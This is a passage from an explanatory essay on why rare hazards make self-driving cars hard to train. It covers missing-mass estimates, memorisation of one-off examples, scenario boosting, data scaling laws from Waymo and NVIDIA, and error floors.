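A kind of case seen only once was new when it appeared, so if many of the cases collected so far are one-offs, the next case is likely to be of a new kind too. This estimate can be made without knowing how many kinds exist.

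In the earlier example of 10,000 kinds of hazard, each kind occurs once per 100 million miles, so a car meets some hazard every 10,000 miles. If hazards occur at random, the share of kinds that a fleet has not met after driving m miles is e^(−m ÷ 100,000,000).

| Miles driven | Hazards met | Kinds never met | Kinds met once | Good-Turing estimate | Miles between hazards of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
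| 10 million | 1,000 | 9,048 | 905 | 90% | 11,000 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 3,679 | 3,679 | 37% | 27,000 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | Fewer than 1 | 4 or 5 | 0.005% | 220 million |

After ten million miles, the fleet has encountered 1,000 hazards, but about 90% of the kinds of hazard are still unseen. It takes a billion miles to see almost all of them. A company with 100 test cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would need 200 years to drive a billion miles. The fleet of 10,000 cars would need two years, but it would be carrying passengers during that time.

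The missing mass measures how much the model has to handle without examples. It is not an error rate, because a car can handle a hazard that is missing from its training data. After 100 million miles, the cars in the table meet a new kind of hazard every 27,000 miles. To match the American death rate, they could kill someone in only about one in 3,300 of these encounters, even if nothing else ever went wrong.

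### When the tail has no end

The example is easier than a realistic case because it has a fixed number of equally likely hazards. In a more realistic tail, some hazards are much rarer than others, and there is always a rarer one. Ben-Hamou and colleagues describe such tails by how many kinds of hazard have a probability above a small threshold x. If this number grows in proportion to x^(−α) as x shrinks, with α between 0 and 1, then after n cases the missing mass (the total probability of the hazards not yet seen) shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(α−1).

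With α = ½, a hundred times as much data reduces the missing mass by only a factor of ten. Suppose that after ten million miles, 10% of the hazards a fleet meets are of kinds it has not met before. To reach the 0.005% in the last row of the table, the fleet would have to drive 40 trillion miles, about as much as everyone in the United States drives in twelve years. If 100 of the kinds met so far have turned up only once, doubling the mileage would reveal about 83 new kinds.

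People in the industry disagree about whether driving has a tail like this. Koopman thinks the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the tail huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". Neither side gives a number, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as a separate kind of edge case. For example, a fallen motorcyclist at night in the rain could be a new hazard or a variation on an old one.

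The choice of how finely to divide the data into states can greatly change the estimate, as Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) found with wearable motion sensors in *Blind-Spot Mass*. Recordings of two people contained 14 activities, which became 78 states when the researchers also distinguished the sensor's tilt and the movement's intensity. With an even finer division, they estimated that about 95% of what a model would meet in use falls into states with fewer than five examples. The right division matches how the model generalises, which nobody knows in advance.

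Even with a fixed list of kinds, *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a given percentage for every possible distribution, although Good-Turing does so for heavy tails. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many scenarios must be recorded for a dataset to contain, with a chosen level of confidence, every category above a chosen frequency. Rarer categories may still be missing, and if the tail is endless, some categories will always fall below the chosen frequency.

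### Memorising single examples

Many kinds of situation appear in the data exactly once. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that when data has a long tail, a model has to fit these isolated examples closely. Statisticians long advised against doing so, because such examples may be flukes or labelling mistakes.

In his model, the data are a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. When a subpopulation has a single example among n, it may be so rare that it will hardly ever turn up again, in which case learning the example gains almost nothing. Or it may have a frequency of around 1/n, in which case learning the example improves the answers for the whole subpopulation. Nobody can tell which is true from a single example. In a long-tailed distribution, the subpopulations with frequencies around 1/n together make up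 a substantial share of all cases, so the best policy is to learn every isolated example, including those from much rarer subpopulations.

Feldman defines memorisation by how much including an example in the training data raises the probability that the trained model predicts the example's recorded label. If the increase is large, say above 0.5, the model has memorised the label.

He also calculates how much not memorising raises the error rate. Suppose there are 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these one-off examples has an error rate about seven percentage points higher. Most of the 15% comes from kinds the learner has never seen. By the Good-Turing estimate,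 these make up about 17% of new cases, the same as the share of one-off examples, and the learner can only guess their labels, with one chance in ten of being right.

As evidence, Feldman cites experiments with differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can influence the model. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 98% with this protection and 99.2% without it. On photographs of house numbers, it was 82.7% with the protection and 92.8% without it. Private training also adds random noise, which could lower accuracy by itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of limiting each example's influence.

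Large neural networks often fit 95% to 100% of their training examples, including isolated ones, so a rare example's small weight in the average does not always stop a model from learning it. But memorising one clip of a fallen motorcyclist may not help the model recognise another in different clothes on a different road. Feldman assumes that what a model learns from one example does carry over to the rest of that example's subpopulation. If it does, a single mislabelled clip can also make the model wrong about the whole subpopulation.

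His conclusion also assumes that, for many kinds, a learner cannot predict the label without having seen an example. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can combine memorised rare examples to handle combinations they have never seen. That would help with the worker and the stop sign, but not with an object that resembles nothing in the data.

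### Searching fleets for rare cases

Companies can collect rare cases on purpose. If eight million cars each drove 10,000 miles a year, together they would meet each of the 10,000 hazards about 800 times. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), more than eight million vehicles upload data to the company every day. It is difficult to find the few seconds of this data that show rare hazards.

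Tesla has proposed a method it calls shadow mode, which compares what the human driver does with what the software would have done and saves the moments when they differ. This can find unknown kinds of hazard, because drivers can swerve around a hazard that nobody has described in advance. But it misses cases where the driver and the software make the same mistake, and it flags harmless differences in driving style. Liu and Feng note that Tesla has given no details in the scientific literature, so outsiders cannot tell how well it works.

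Another approach is to filter the data in stages. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, first discard the moments that are obviously safe, then train a classifier on the harder remainder, and then refine its predictions using only the episodes that ended in a critical event. They report fewer missed events and false alarms than with standard methods, on data with more than 10,000 ordinary moments for each critical one. However, they tested the method on two simple simulations, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker. The filter also learns from labelled critical events, so it is better at finding known kinds of event than new ones.

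If the tail of rare events is endless, collecting more examples may never be enough. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazards might be too expensive, even if the car handles every known one.

A hazard can also persist after developers find it and try to fix it. Waymo updated its school bus software on 17 November 2025 and told Axios that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, the latest on 12 January. The count does not include the buses that the cars stopped for correctly, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behavior hard to train away, but this may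 not be the explanation, since Waymo says that it does not rely on a pure end-to-end system.

### Simulated and generated scenes

Engineers can make artificial recordings when they don't have enough real ones. Mobileye's Genario tool recreates a failure as a photorealistic scene, then varies the light, weather, road layout and position of obstacles. It can turn one clip of a fallen rider into thousands, including versions in snow, in fog and at night, so the model has more than a single example to memorise.

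Simulation mostly produces more examples of known kinds of scenes, since someone or something has to specify what each scene should contain. Random variation can produce combinations that no engineer thought of, but only from elements already in the simulator, so people in yellow raincoats won't appear unless someone has included them. Liu and Feng add that realistic dangerous scenes are hard to generate because they are rare, so many methods produce only short scenes with few moving objects.

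*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes how the standard ISO 21448 deals with this limitation. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and developers are supposed to minimize the set of unknown hazardous ones. A thousand versions of the fallen rider do little to shrink that set, although they may make a known hazard much less dangerous.

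### Scenario boosting

Mobileye's most ambitious proposal combines searching and generating with a different training objective. It takes its name from boosting, an older method that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that ordinary boosting has two fatal limitations for driving. A single wrong label can derail it, because the model can never get that example "right", and it can use only the examples in the training set. They therefore propose to look for the worst scenario instead of the worst example:

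min_θ max_{s ∈ S} E_{(x,y) ∼ G(s)} [loss(f_θ(x), y)]

Here θ is the model's adjustable numbers, s is a scenario such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and S is the set of all scenarios. G(s) is a source of varied examples of that scenario, each with an input x and a label y, and E is the average over those examples. The inner part of the formula finds the scenario with the highest average loss, and training then adjusts θ to reduce it. One mislabelled clip has little effect on an average over many variations. The objective no longer weights scenarios by their probability, so the fallen motorcyclist counts as much as a common scenario.

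An AI agent called Meteor searches for the bad scenarios in a loop. It uses a model that interprets images and text, and an index of millions of hours of driving. Each clip in the index has a written description and scores for qualities such as rarity and visibility.

1. Meteor examines the driving model's failures on the training data and proposes a cause. One example is that the model overlooks pedestrians whose head or legs are hidden.
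2. It writes search queries that should find similar cases, such as "torso visible, no legs" or "feet hidden by car hood".
3. It retrieves matching clips and, where there are too few, has a generative model make more.
4. It tests the driving model on them. If the loss is significantly worse than average, it accepts the proposed cause.
5. The driving model trains on these clips, and the loop starts again.

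Meteor can multiply known kinds of failure and also find kinds that engineers had not noticed. But it starts from failures in data that Mobileye already has, and it can only search for scenarios it can describe. Mobileye says the tool does not target "black swan" events, meaning combinations too unusual to train against. Meteor therefore cannot cover most of the missing mass, except where a generated variation happens to resemble a new hazard.

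One drawback of the objective is that it doesn't account for how often a scenario occurs, so training can put as much effort into an aeroplane on the road as into a child behind a parked car. The formula also has no term for severity, although severity could be reflected in the loss or in the choice of scenarios.

All of this comes from Mobileye's description of its own product. Its two posts, both from 27 May 2026, report no measured results, such as how many failures Meteor has found or how far error rates fell after retraining. The design addresses the complaint about average loss well in principle, but without such figures outsiders cannot tell how much safer it makes a car.

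### Transfer from broadly trained models

Transfer learning relies on what a model has learned elsewhere, whereas the other approaches try to add the hazard to the driving data. Engineers first train the model on a vast collection of pictures and text from the internet, then on driving. The internet collection probably includes fallen motorcyclists and aeroplanes on roads, even if no camera car has ever recorded them. Liu and Feng point out that people usually learn to drive in under 100 hours, which suggests that general knowledge can replace much practice.

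If this works, it undermines Feldman's assumption that a learner often needs an example of each kind. A model that has learned what a mattress is, and that soft objects can hide hard ones, might brake the first time a mattress appears on the motorway. This is the only reply that could deal with a kind of hazard nobody has found yet.

Recognising a hazard is easier than acting on it correctly. A model may perfectly describe a worker with a stop sign and still drive off too early. Liu and Feng call vision-language models promising but warn that they hallucinate, or confidently produce false statements. They base their case for transfer on the comparison with human learners and on results in language and image tasks, not on error rates in rare traffic scenes. Koopman is more dismissive and says that machine learning has no common sense, but he does not support this with tests either.

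A convincing test would compare two driving models in closed loop, one with broad pretraining and one without, on hazards that engineers had kept out of the driving data. Even a good result would cover only the hazards someone thought to include.

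## How fast error falls as data grows

Instead of hunting for rare cases, a company can simply collect more of everything. How much this helps depends on the learning curve, which shows how a model's error falls as its training data grow. Researchers often find that the curve is close to a power law:

error ≈ c × n^(−α)

Here n is the number of training examples, c is a constant, and α sets how steep the curve is. (This is not the α that described the tail of hazards in the previous section.) Cutting the error by a factor of k requires k^(1/α) times as much data, so small differences in α greatly change how much data is needed.

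| α | Effect of doubling the data | Data needed for one more nine | Data needed for a hundredfold cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Error falls by 50% | 10 times as much | 10² times as much |
| 0.5 | Error falls by 29% | 100 times | 10⁴ times |
| 0.28 | Error falls by 18% | 3,700 times | About 10⁷ times |
| 0.1 | Error falls by 7% | 10 billion times | 10²⁰ times |

Suppose a model trained on a million miles of driving makes one wrong decision in 1,000, and the company needs one in 100,000, roughly what the imaginary fleet of 10,000 cars requires. With α = 1, the model needs 100 million miles of data, which the fleet can drive in about ten weeks. With α = 0.5, it needs ten billion miles, which would take the fleet about 20 years. With α = 0.28, it needs 14 trillion miles, about as much as everyone in the United States drives in four years. With α = 0.1, the whole country would have to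 drive for about 30 trillion years.

### Where the rates 1/n and 1/√n come from

Statistical theory offers two standard rates, and both are much faster than most of the curves that researchers measure on large neural networks.

The faster rate, 1/n, applies when the labels contain no randomness and the model can reproduce all of them. Suppose a car should brake for any obstacle nearer than a certain distance, and a model must learn that distance, which is between 0 and 100 metres. The threshold must lie between the farthest obstacle labelled "brake" and the nearest one labelled "don't brake". With 100 examples at random distances, that gap is about two metres wide, and with 1,000 it is about 20 centimetres. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) gives the same rate for the perceptron, a simple model that separates two classes with a straight boundary, when another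 perceptron supplies the labels.

The slower rate, 1/√n, is typical when labels are partly random, for instance because drivers disagree about when to brake. Every rule then makes some mistakes on the recorded data, and training has to find the rule that makes the fewest. If one rule is wrong 10% of the time and another 10.1%, it takes about 90,000 examples before the random fluctuation in each rule's measured error rate is as small as the difference between them. A difference ten times smaller takes nine million. The 1/√n rate is a worst case, and mild randomness may slow learning less. More data shrinks only the gap between the model and the best possible rule, so if the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, the model's error will not fall below 10%.

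Both rates assume a model of fixed size that learns something general from every example. For example, an obstacle at 40 metres helps locate the threshold for all obstacles. A long tail of rare cases can break this assumption, because a clip of a fallen motorcyclist may teach a model nothing about a mattress on the road.

### Constant work for each nine

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, has a rule of thumb that sounds much more hopeful than the table. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and reaching 99% takes as much work again. Karpathy used the rule to explain why a perfect ride in an early Waymo car, in about 2014, did not mean that a product was close. He thought that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.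 At that pace, going from one nine to five would take seven to ten years. This estimate is rough, because he was unsure how many nines Tesla had gained and did not say what unit they applied to.

Each nine can take the same amount of work without taking the same amount of data. If each took another million miles of data, error would fall exponentially, and nine more would take only nine million miles. On a power-law curve, each nine multiplies the data needed. With α = 0.5, the factor is 100, so a company that has one nine after a million miles needs 100 million miles for the second and ten billion for the third.

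Karpathy's rule and the power law can both be true if each day of work yields more data than the last. A company whose data grow tenfold every year has a hundred times as much after two years, so with α = 0.5 it gains a nine every two years while doing the same amount of work each year. Data can't grow this fast for long, because the number of cars is limited. Engineers can also get lower error from the same number of examples by correcting labels, adding a sensor or enlarging the network. The nines Karpathy remembers include the effects of all such work, so they are weak evidence about α.

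The same distinction explains part of the disagreement between Vance and Seltz-Axmacher. Vance, like Karpathy, counted engineering effort. Seltz-Axmacher claimed that costs rise exponentially, which follows from a power law if data is the main cost.

### The signal-to-noise argument

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, try to derive how slowly error should fall as driving data grows. They assume that 90% of examples are of one common type with two equally good answers, such as changing lanes now or a moment later. The recording shows only one of them, so the label is effectively a coin flip. The other 10% of examples are divided among a great many rare cases, each with one correct answer. A small neural network learns from these examples, adjusting its weights after each one.

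1. A rare case with probability p turns up about pT times in T training steps. Each time, it pushes the relevant weight in the same direction, so the total push (the signal) is about pT.
2. The common examples also push this weight, but at random, because their labels are coin flips. Random pushes partly cancel, and their sum grows only with √T. In a problem with d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each push points in the direction that matters for this rare case. The noise is therefore about √(T/d).
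3. The network learns the case reliably only when the signal is at least as large as the noise. Setting pT equal to √(T/d) gives T = 1/(d × p²), so a case that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many steps.
4. The rare cases follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1. A small β means a heavy tail. If the network has learned all cases down to rank i, its remaining error ε is the total probability of the rest, which is proportional to i^(1−β). The probability p of the next case to learn is then proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)).
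5. Substituting this p into step 3 makes T proportional to 1/ε^(2β/(β−1)). Solved for the error, this is a power law with α = (β − 1)/(2β).

For example, if p is one in a million and d is 10,000, the network needs 100 million steps. By then it has seen the rare case 100 times, and both signal and noise are about 100. If the case is ten times rarer, the network needs ten billion steps and must see the case 1,000 times.

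The formula gives α = 0.25 for β = 2 and α = 0.1 for β = 1.25. Even for an extremely light tail, α cannot exceed 0.5. Liu and Feng's argument about rare events has much the same structure.

### Testing the signal-to-noise argument

In the fourth step, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the correct label of each rare case can be chosen arbitrarily, for instance by a coin flip, which is probably not true of driving. Under this assumption, knowing the right answer for a thousand rare cases tells a network nothing about the next one. On the road, a fallen motorcyclist, a fallen cyclist and a mattress all call for slowing down or steering around them, so a network that learns this from one has already learned something about how to handle the others.

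The noise also matters less than the formula suggests, and is the main obstacle only for cases with a probability below 1/d. With d = 10,000, the formula gives only 100 steps for a case that occurs once in 1,000 examples, but the case probably won't have appeared by then.

The derivation also does not show that the noise term persists to the end of training. Each of the network's hidden units switches on for some inputs and off for others, and an example does not change the weights of a unit that is off. In the ideal solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, the unit that handles a rare case is off for every common example. Once training gets close to that solution, the coin flips should no longer disturb that unit's weights, though the noise could still slow down early training.

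Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that heavy tails and ambiguous answers create "fundamental information-theoretic limits", but their derivation covers only one training method on one kind of network. Under their assumptions about the data, a program that stored each rare example with its label would need to see each case only once. Its error would be the missing mass, the total probability of cases not yet seen. For a Zipf tail, this shrinks with an exponent of (β − 1)/β, twice the exponent in the derivation.

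| β | α if noise hides rare cases | Data for a hundredfold cut | α if seeing a case once is enough | Data for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 10⁶ times as much | 0.67 | 10³ times as much |
| 2 | 0.25 | 10⁸ times | 0.5 | 10⁴ times |
| 1.25 | 0.1 | 10²⁰ times | 0.2 | 10¹⁰ times |

A weaker version of the argument holds even without noise. If training on one rare case doesn't help a network with others, a heavy tail still makes error fall slowly as data grows. The rate depends on β, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give no measured value of β for driving and report no experiments. Their derivation uses a network with a single hidden layer, and they conjecture without proof that deeper networks would do worse. Their post ends by directing readers to Meteor, so Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion that collecting more data is not enough.

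### The Chinchilla exponent

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support the derivation with a measurement. They write that under the "Chinchilla law" the error of language models falls with an exponent below 0.1 as data grows, and calculate that cutting the error a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times as much data.

This is not what the Chinchilla research found. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, plus a large one named Chinchilla, and fitted the formula

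loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The exponent for data is 0.28. The figure below 0.1 matches an earlier result by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who measured 0.095 for data, 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for compute, the total amount of calculation used in training.

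The two exponents can't be compared directly, because they describe different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law in which the whole loss falls toward zero. Hoffmann and colleagues added a constant, 1.69, and their exponent describes only the part of the loss above it. Their larger exponent therefore doesn't show that language models learn three times faster than Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua think. For a very large model, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss from 2.34 to 2.03, or by 13%. Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts a 20% drop for the same increase, despite its smaller exponent. If the constant is real, no amount of data will cut the total loss a hundredfold.

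The exponents are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed the data and found that the published formula does not fit them well. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same kind of formula to a different text dataset, requiring the exponents for data and model size to be equal, and got 0.35. For machine translation, Sorscher and colleagues cite exponents from 0.35 to 0.48, depending on the language pair. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that such exponents are not necessarily universal, and that even the power-law shape may come from fitting too rigid a formula to the data.

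Slow learning in language models can also be explained without noise drowning out rare cases. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent for data from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text. Their formula has no adjustable numbers, yet it closely matched the learning curves of models trained on two text collections. A small exponent therefore doesn't favor the signal-to-noise argument over other explanations.

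A larger problem is that all these curves measure loss, not error rate. If half of all people who write "a cup of" continue with "tea" and half with "coffee", a perfect model gives each word a probability of 50% and incurs a loss whichever word follows, although it has made no mistake. A driving model can lower its loss without preventing any crashes, by predicting more exactly how people drift within their lanes. But small improvements in loss can also bring large improvements on practical tasks, as Sorscher and colleagues note. A car company therefore cannot use an exponent for language loss to work out how many miles of driving data it needs to halve its crash rate.

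### Waymo: 447,000 hours of driving

Two companies have measured learning curves for driving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. The models took as input the records of Waymo's perception software rather than camera images: the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and the movements of nearby road users over the past five seconds. They predicted the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds.

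The team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, at seven compute budgets. For each budget, they looked for the combination of model size and amount of data that gave the lowest loss. That loss fell as a power law of compute. When the budget grew tenfold, the best model had about 4.3 times as many parameters and trained on 2.8 times as many examples. At the same budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed more data, perhaps because uncommon driving situations take many examples to learn.

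The team then tested the models in closed loop. They briefly trained each model to follow a route and let it drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time, among recorded and simulated road users. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths. The software chose one that was close to the others, favoring progress along the route, and drove its first tenth of a second. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or if its progress differed significantly from the human driver's.

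The number of failures also fell roughly as a power law of compute. This is the best evidence so far that larger models and more data improve driving as well as prediction. However, the failure count includes differences in pace as well as collisions, so a car that safely waits where the human went ahead can count as a failure, and the curve does not show how fast collisions alone decline. Baniodeh and colleagues also caution that their compute budgets span little more than a factor of 100, which is too narrow a range to establish a power law for any of the driving measures.

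A power law plus a constant fit both loss and failures better than a power law alone, so the curves may be approaching a floor. The team could not tell whether the floor comes from driving itself or from their data and inputs.

In another of their experiments, models trained only on the movements of other road users also learned to predict the movements of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of observing others were worth two to three miles of the car's own recorded driving. A car on a busy street can record many others at once, so this could make data much cheaper to collect, although all of these observations came from Waymo's own vehicles.

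### NVIDIA: 16 to 8,192 hours

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, asked more directly how much a model gains from additional data. They started with 16 hours of driving and doubled the amount nine times, up to 8,192 hours, with recordings from more than ten countries. The training and test recordings came from separate areas, so a model could not do well by remembering a road. Their main model takes one front-camera image, the car's current motion and an instruction such as "turn", and outputs a path for the next three seconds. The team measured the endpoint error, the distance between the end of the model's path and the human driver's actual position after three seconds.

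The last doubling of data, from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, reduced the endpoint error by less than 3%, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. The team extrapolated the curve to estimate how much more data further improvements would take.

| Further improvement in endpoint error | Additional driving data |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 hours |
| 3% | About 29,000 hours |
| 5% | About 273,000 hours |

These figures look like the result of a very small α, but the fitted α is about 0.4, which is quite high. The cause is a constant in the formula:

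error ÷ error at 16 hours = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

At 8,192 hours, the formula gives an error of 0.581, close to its limit of 0.543. Even unlimited data would therefore reduce the endpoint error by only about another 6% or 7%, and the data needed for each additional percent rises steeply as the curve approaches that limit. The team found that their formulas were usually too optimistic. A version fitted to at most 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that took 8,192.

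The limit is partly due to the model. With a larger image-processing component, the model needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match what the original achieved with 8,192. The average error also mostly reflects routine driving, because 92% of the data consisted of staying in lane. At 8,192 hours, the original model's endpoint error was 0.88 metres for staying in lane and 1.73 metres for turns.

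For the closed-loop test, the team ran models in a photorealistic simulator on two highway routes with little traffic, and measured how far the car drove before leaving the road. The distance increased with more training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre. Altering the training images to resemble the simulator's did not help, and neither did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path. Increasing the data 32-fold, from 256 to 8,192 hours, kept improving the predicted paths but did not make the car drive further.

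### Why the simulated results differ

The two studies measured different things, so their seemingly contradictory results on closed-loop driving may be compatible. Naumann and colleagues increased the data while mostly keeping the size of the network fixed. Baniodeh and colleagues increased both together, and the NVIDIA results show that extra data help a larger network more. Waymo's full dataset was also about 55 times the size of NVIDIA's largest.

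Waymo's models also had an easier task. They received the locations of other road users from perception software, whereas NVIDIA's model had to work from one camera image, which was artificial in the simulator. Waymo's planner could compare 128 possible paths, while NVIDIA's model had only one.

Test length matters because models trained by imitation compound their errors in closed loop, which Naumann and colleagues consider part of the reason for the plateau. Waymo's runs ended after 30 seconds, which left less time for mistakes to build up, while NVIDIA's continued until the car left the road. Settling the matter would require testing both kinds of model in the same simulator, with the same definition of failure, while varying only the amount of data.

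Accounts of other results are also inconsistent. An earlier study by Zheng and colleagues used about 30,000 hours of driving. Baniodeh and colleagues say it found a power law in both open and closed loop, while Naumann and colleagues say its closed-loop results levelled off early, as their own did. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) credits the NVIDIA study with steady closed-loop gains, which that study's published results do not show. *DriveVLA-W0* also argues that models make better use of more data when they learn to predict how the whole scene will develop, because a driver's recorded actions contain little information to learn from.

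Later work has made the curves more predictable, but they still don't measure crash rates. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports more than 200 training runs of models that generate driving videos. A law fitted to models with up to 1.1 billion parameters predicted the loss of a nine-billion-parameter model to within 3.6%. Training repeatedly on the same recordings worked about as well as training on new ones, so having only 5,500 hours of data was not yet limiting the models. These results are about generating realistic videos, which a model can do without being able to drive.

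### Choosing data to change the curve

All of these curves describe data added without much selection. Most new recordings resemble old ones, so a model learns little from them, and a company might do better by choosing what to train on.

In the braking example, if a pool contains 10,000 obstacles at random distances, the nearest one on each side of the threshold is only about a centimetre from it. A model trained on those two alone learns the threshold as well as one trained on all 10,000. Someone who can choose which obstacle to label next can always pick one halfway between the nearest labelled obstacles on either side of the threshold. Each label then halves that gap, and ten labels shrink it about a thousandfold, so error falls exponentially with the number of labels instead of as a power law.

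Sorscher and colleagues extended this idea to larger models. They train a model briefly, use it to score how difficult each example is, and train a new model on only a fraction of the examples, chosen by difficulty. In their mathematical analysis of the perceptron, it is better to keep the easy examples when data is scarce, because the model learns the basics from them, and the hard ones when data is plentiful, because the easy ones are then redundant.

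Keeping a fixed share of the data, such as the hardest 10%, helps only for a while, and then error falls as 1/n again. For error to continue falling exponentially, engineers have to keep a smaller and smaller share as the pool grows. In experiments on standard image collections, Sorscher and colleagues observed error falling faster than a power law. But when they compared ten ways of scoring examples on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most did poorly, and the best needed a lot of computing and a label for every image. They developed a method that needs less computing and no labels, and performs about as well as the best one.

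*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) is more pessimistic, arguing that methods that score examples and keep the highest-scoring ones generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less. This is a serious objection because lasting gains require keeping ever smaller shares of the data. An example can also be difficult only because someone mislabelled it.

For driving, there is less evidence, but it points in the same direction as the theory. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites the study by Zheng and colleagues as showing that adding rare scenarios improves a model more than adding random ones. Baniodeh and colleagues, who filtered their recordings only lightly, ask whether their models could have learned more from less data if the scenarios had been harder. Mobileye hopes for the same benefit from its scenario boosting.

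The exponential gains apply only to the number of examples a model trains on. Someone still has to record the full pool from which those examples are selected. Selection saves a lot when labelling and training are the main expenses, but less when the hazard hardly ever happens.

The signal-to-noise formula suggests the limits of discarding data. Suppose engineers keep every clip of a rare case but only a fraction f of the ordinary clips. The signal is still pT, where T is now the number of clips recorded, but the noise falls to √(f × T/d). They then need to record f/(d × p²) clips, so discarding 99% of the ordinary clips reduces the number needed a hundredfold. Discarding a fixed share moves the whole curve down without making it steeper. To make it steeper, they have to discard a larger share of the ordinary clips for rarer cases, as in the perceptron analysis.

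Even perfect selection cannot help with a case that no car has recorded. At best, it makes one recording of each case sufficient, which doubles α. With β = 2, cutting error a hundredfold would then take 10⁴ times as much driving instead of 10⁸. To do better, a company has to use simulated scenes or transfer from broader training.

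## Error that more of the same data does not remove

However well a company chooses its data, the learning curve may level off before the error is low enough. Both the Waymo and the NVIDIA researchers needed a constant to fit their curves. Engineers call this constant the error floor, meaning the error that remains however much more data of the same kind they add:

error ≈ floor + c × n^(−α)

The argument's fourth premise is that error can have a floor, a rate below which more of the same data cannot reduce it. If the floor is one wrong decision in 1,000 and a fleet needs one in 90,000, the fleet cannot reach that rate by collecting more of the same driving data. How much the floor matters depends on its cause. The input may not contain the answer, the labels may be wrong, or the situations in use may differ from those in the data.

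### When the input does not settle the answer

Suppose that in one traffic-light photograph in 500, glare makes it equally likely that the lit lamp is red or amber. The best possible model can only guess, and guesses wrong half the time, so its error rate cannot fall below one in 1,000. In general,

lowest possible error rate = average over all inputs of (1 − probability of the likeliest answer for that input)

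Statisticians call this the Bayes error, or irreducible error, but it is irreducible only for a given kind of input. A second camera with a different exposure, or another image a second later, might show the colour clearly. Extra sensors don't help, though, if the outcome is not yet determined. For example, a pedestrian on the kerb may not have decided whether to step out.

A car may still be able to drive safely when its model cannot always guess the color of a traffic light correctly. If the model gives red and amber a probability of 50% each, the car can brake as if the light were red. This causes some needless stops, which is acceptable as long as doubtful cases are uncommon.

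Several answers can also be right, as when drivers can pass a fallen motorcyclist on either side. Open-loop tests that measure distance from the human's path count passing on the other side as an error, so this part of the error floor comes from the measurement, not the driving. But the ambiguity can still harm the model during training. If the loss is the squared distance from the human's path, the path with the lowest average loss is the mean of the recorded paths, which may hit the motorcyclist. Engineers can avoid this by training the model to generate several possible paths, as Waymo's researchers did.

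### Wrong labels in test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) found that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five paid online workers judged each flagged example they were given. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them accepted it.

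Even MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had 15 wrong labels among its 10,000 test images. According to Vance's essay, the best models make only about ten errors on that test, so their predictions must match at least five of the wrong labels.

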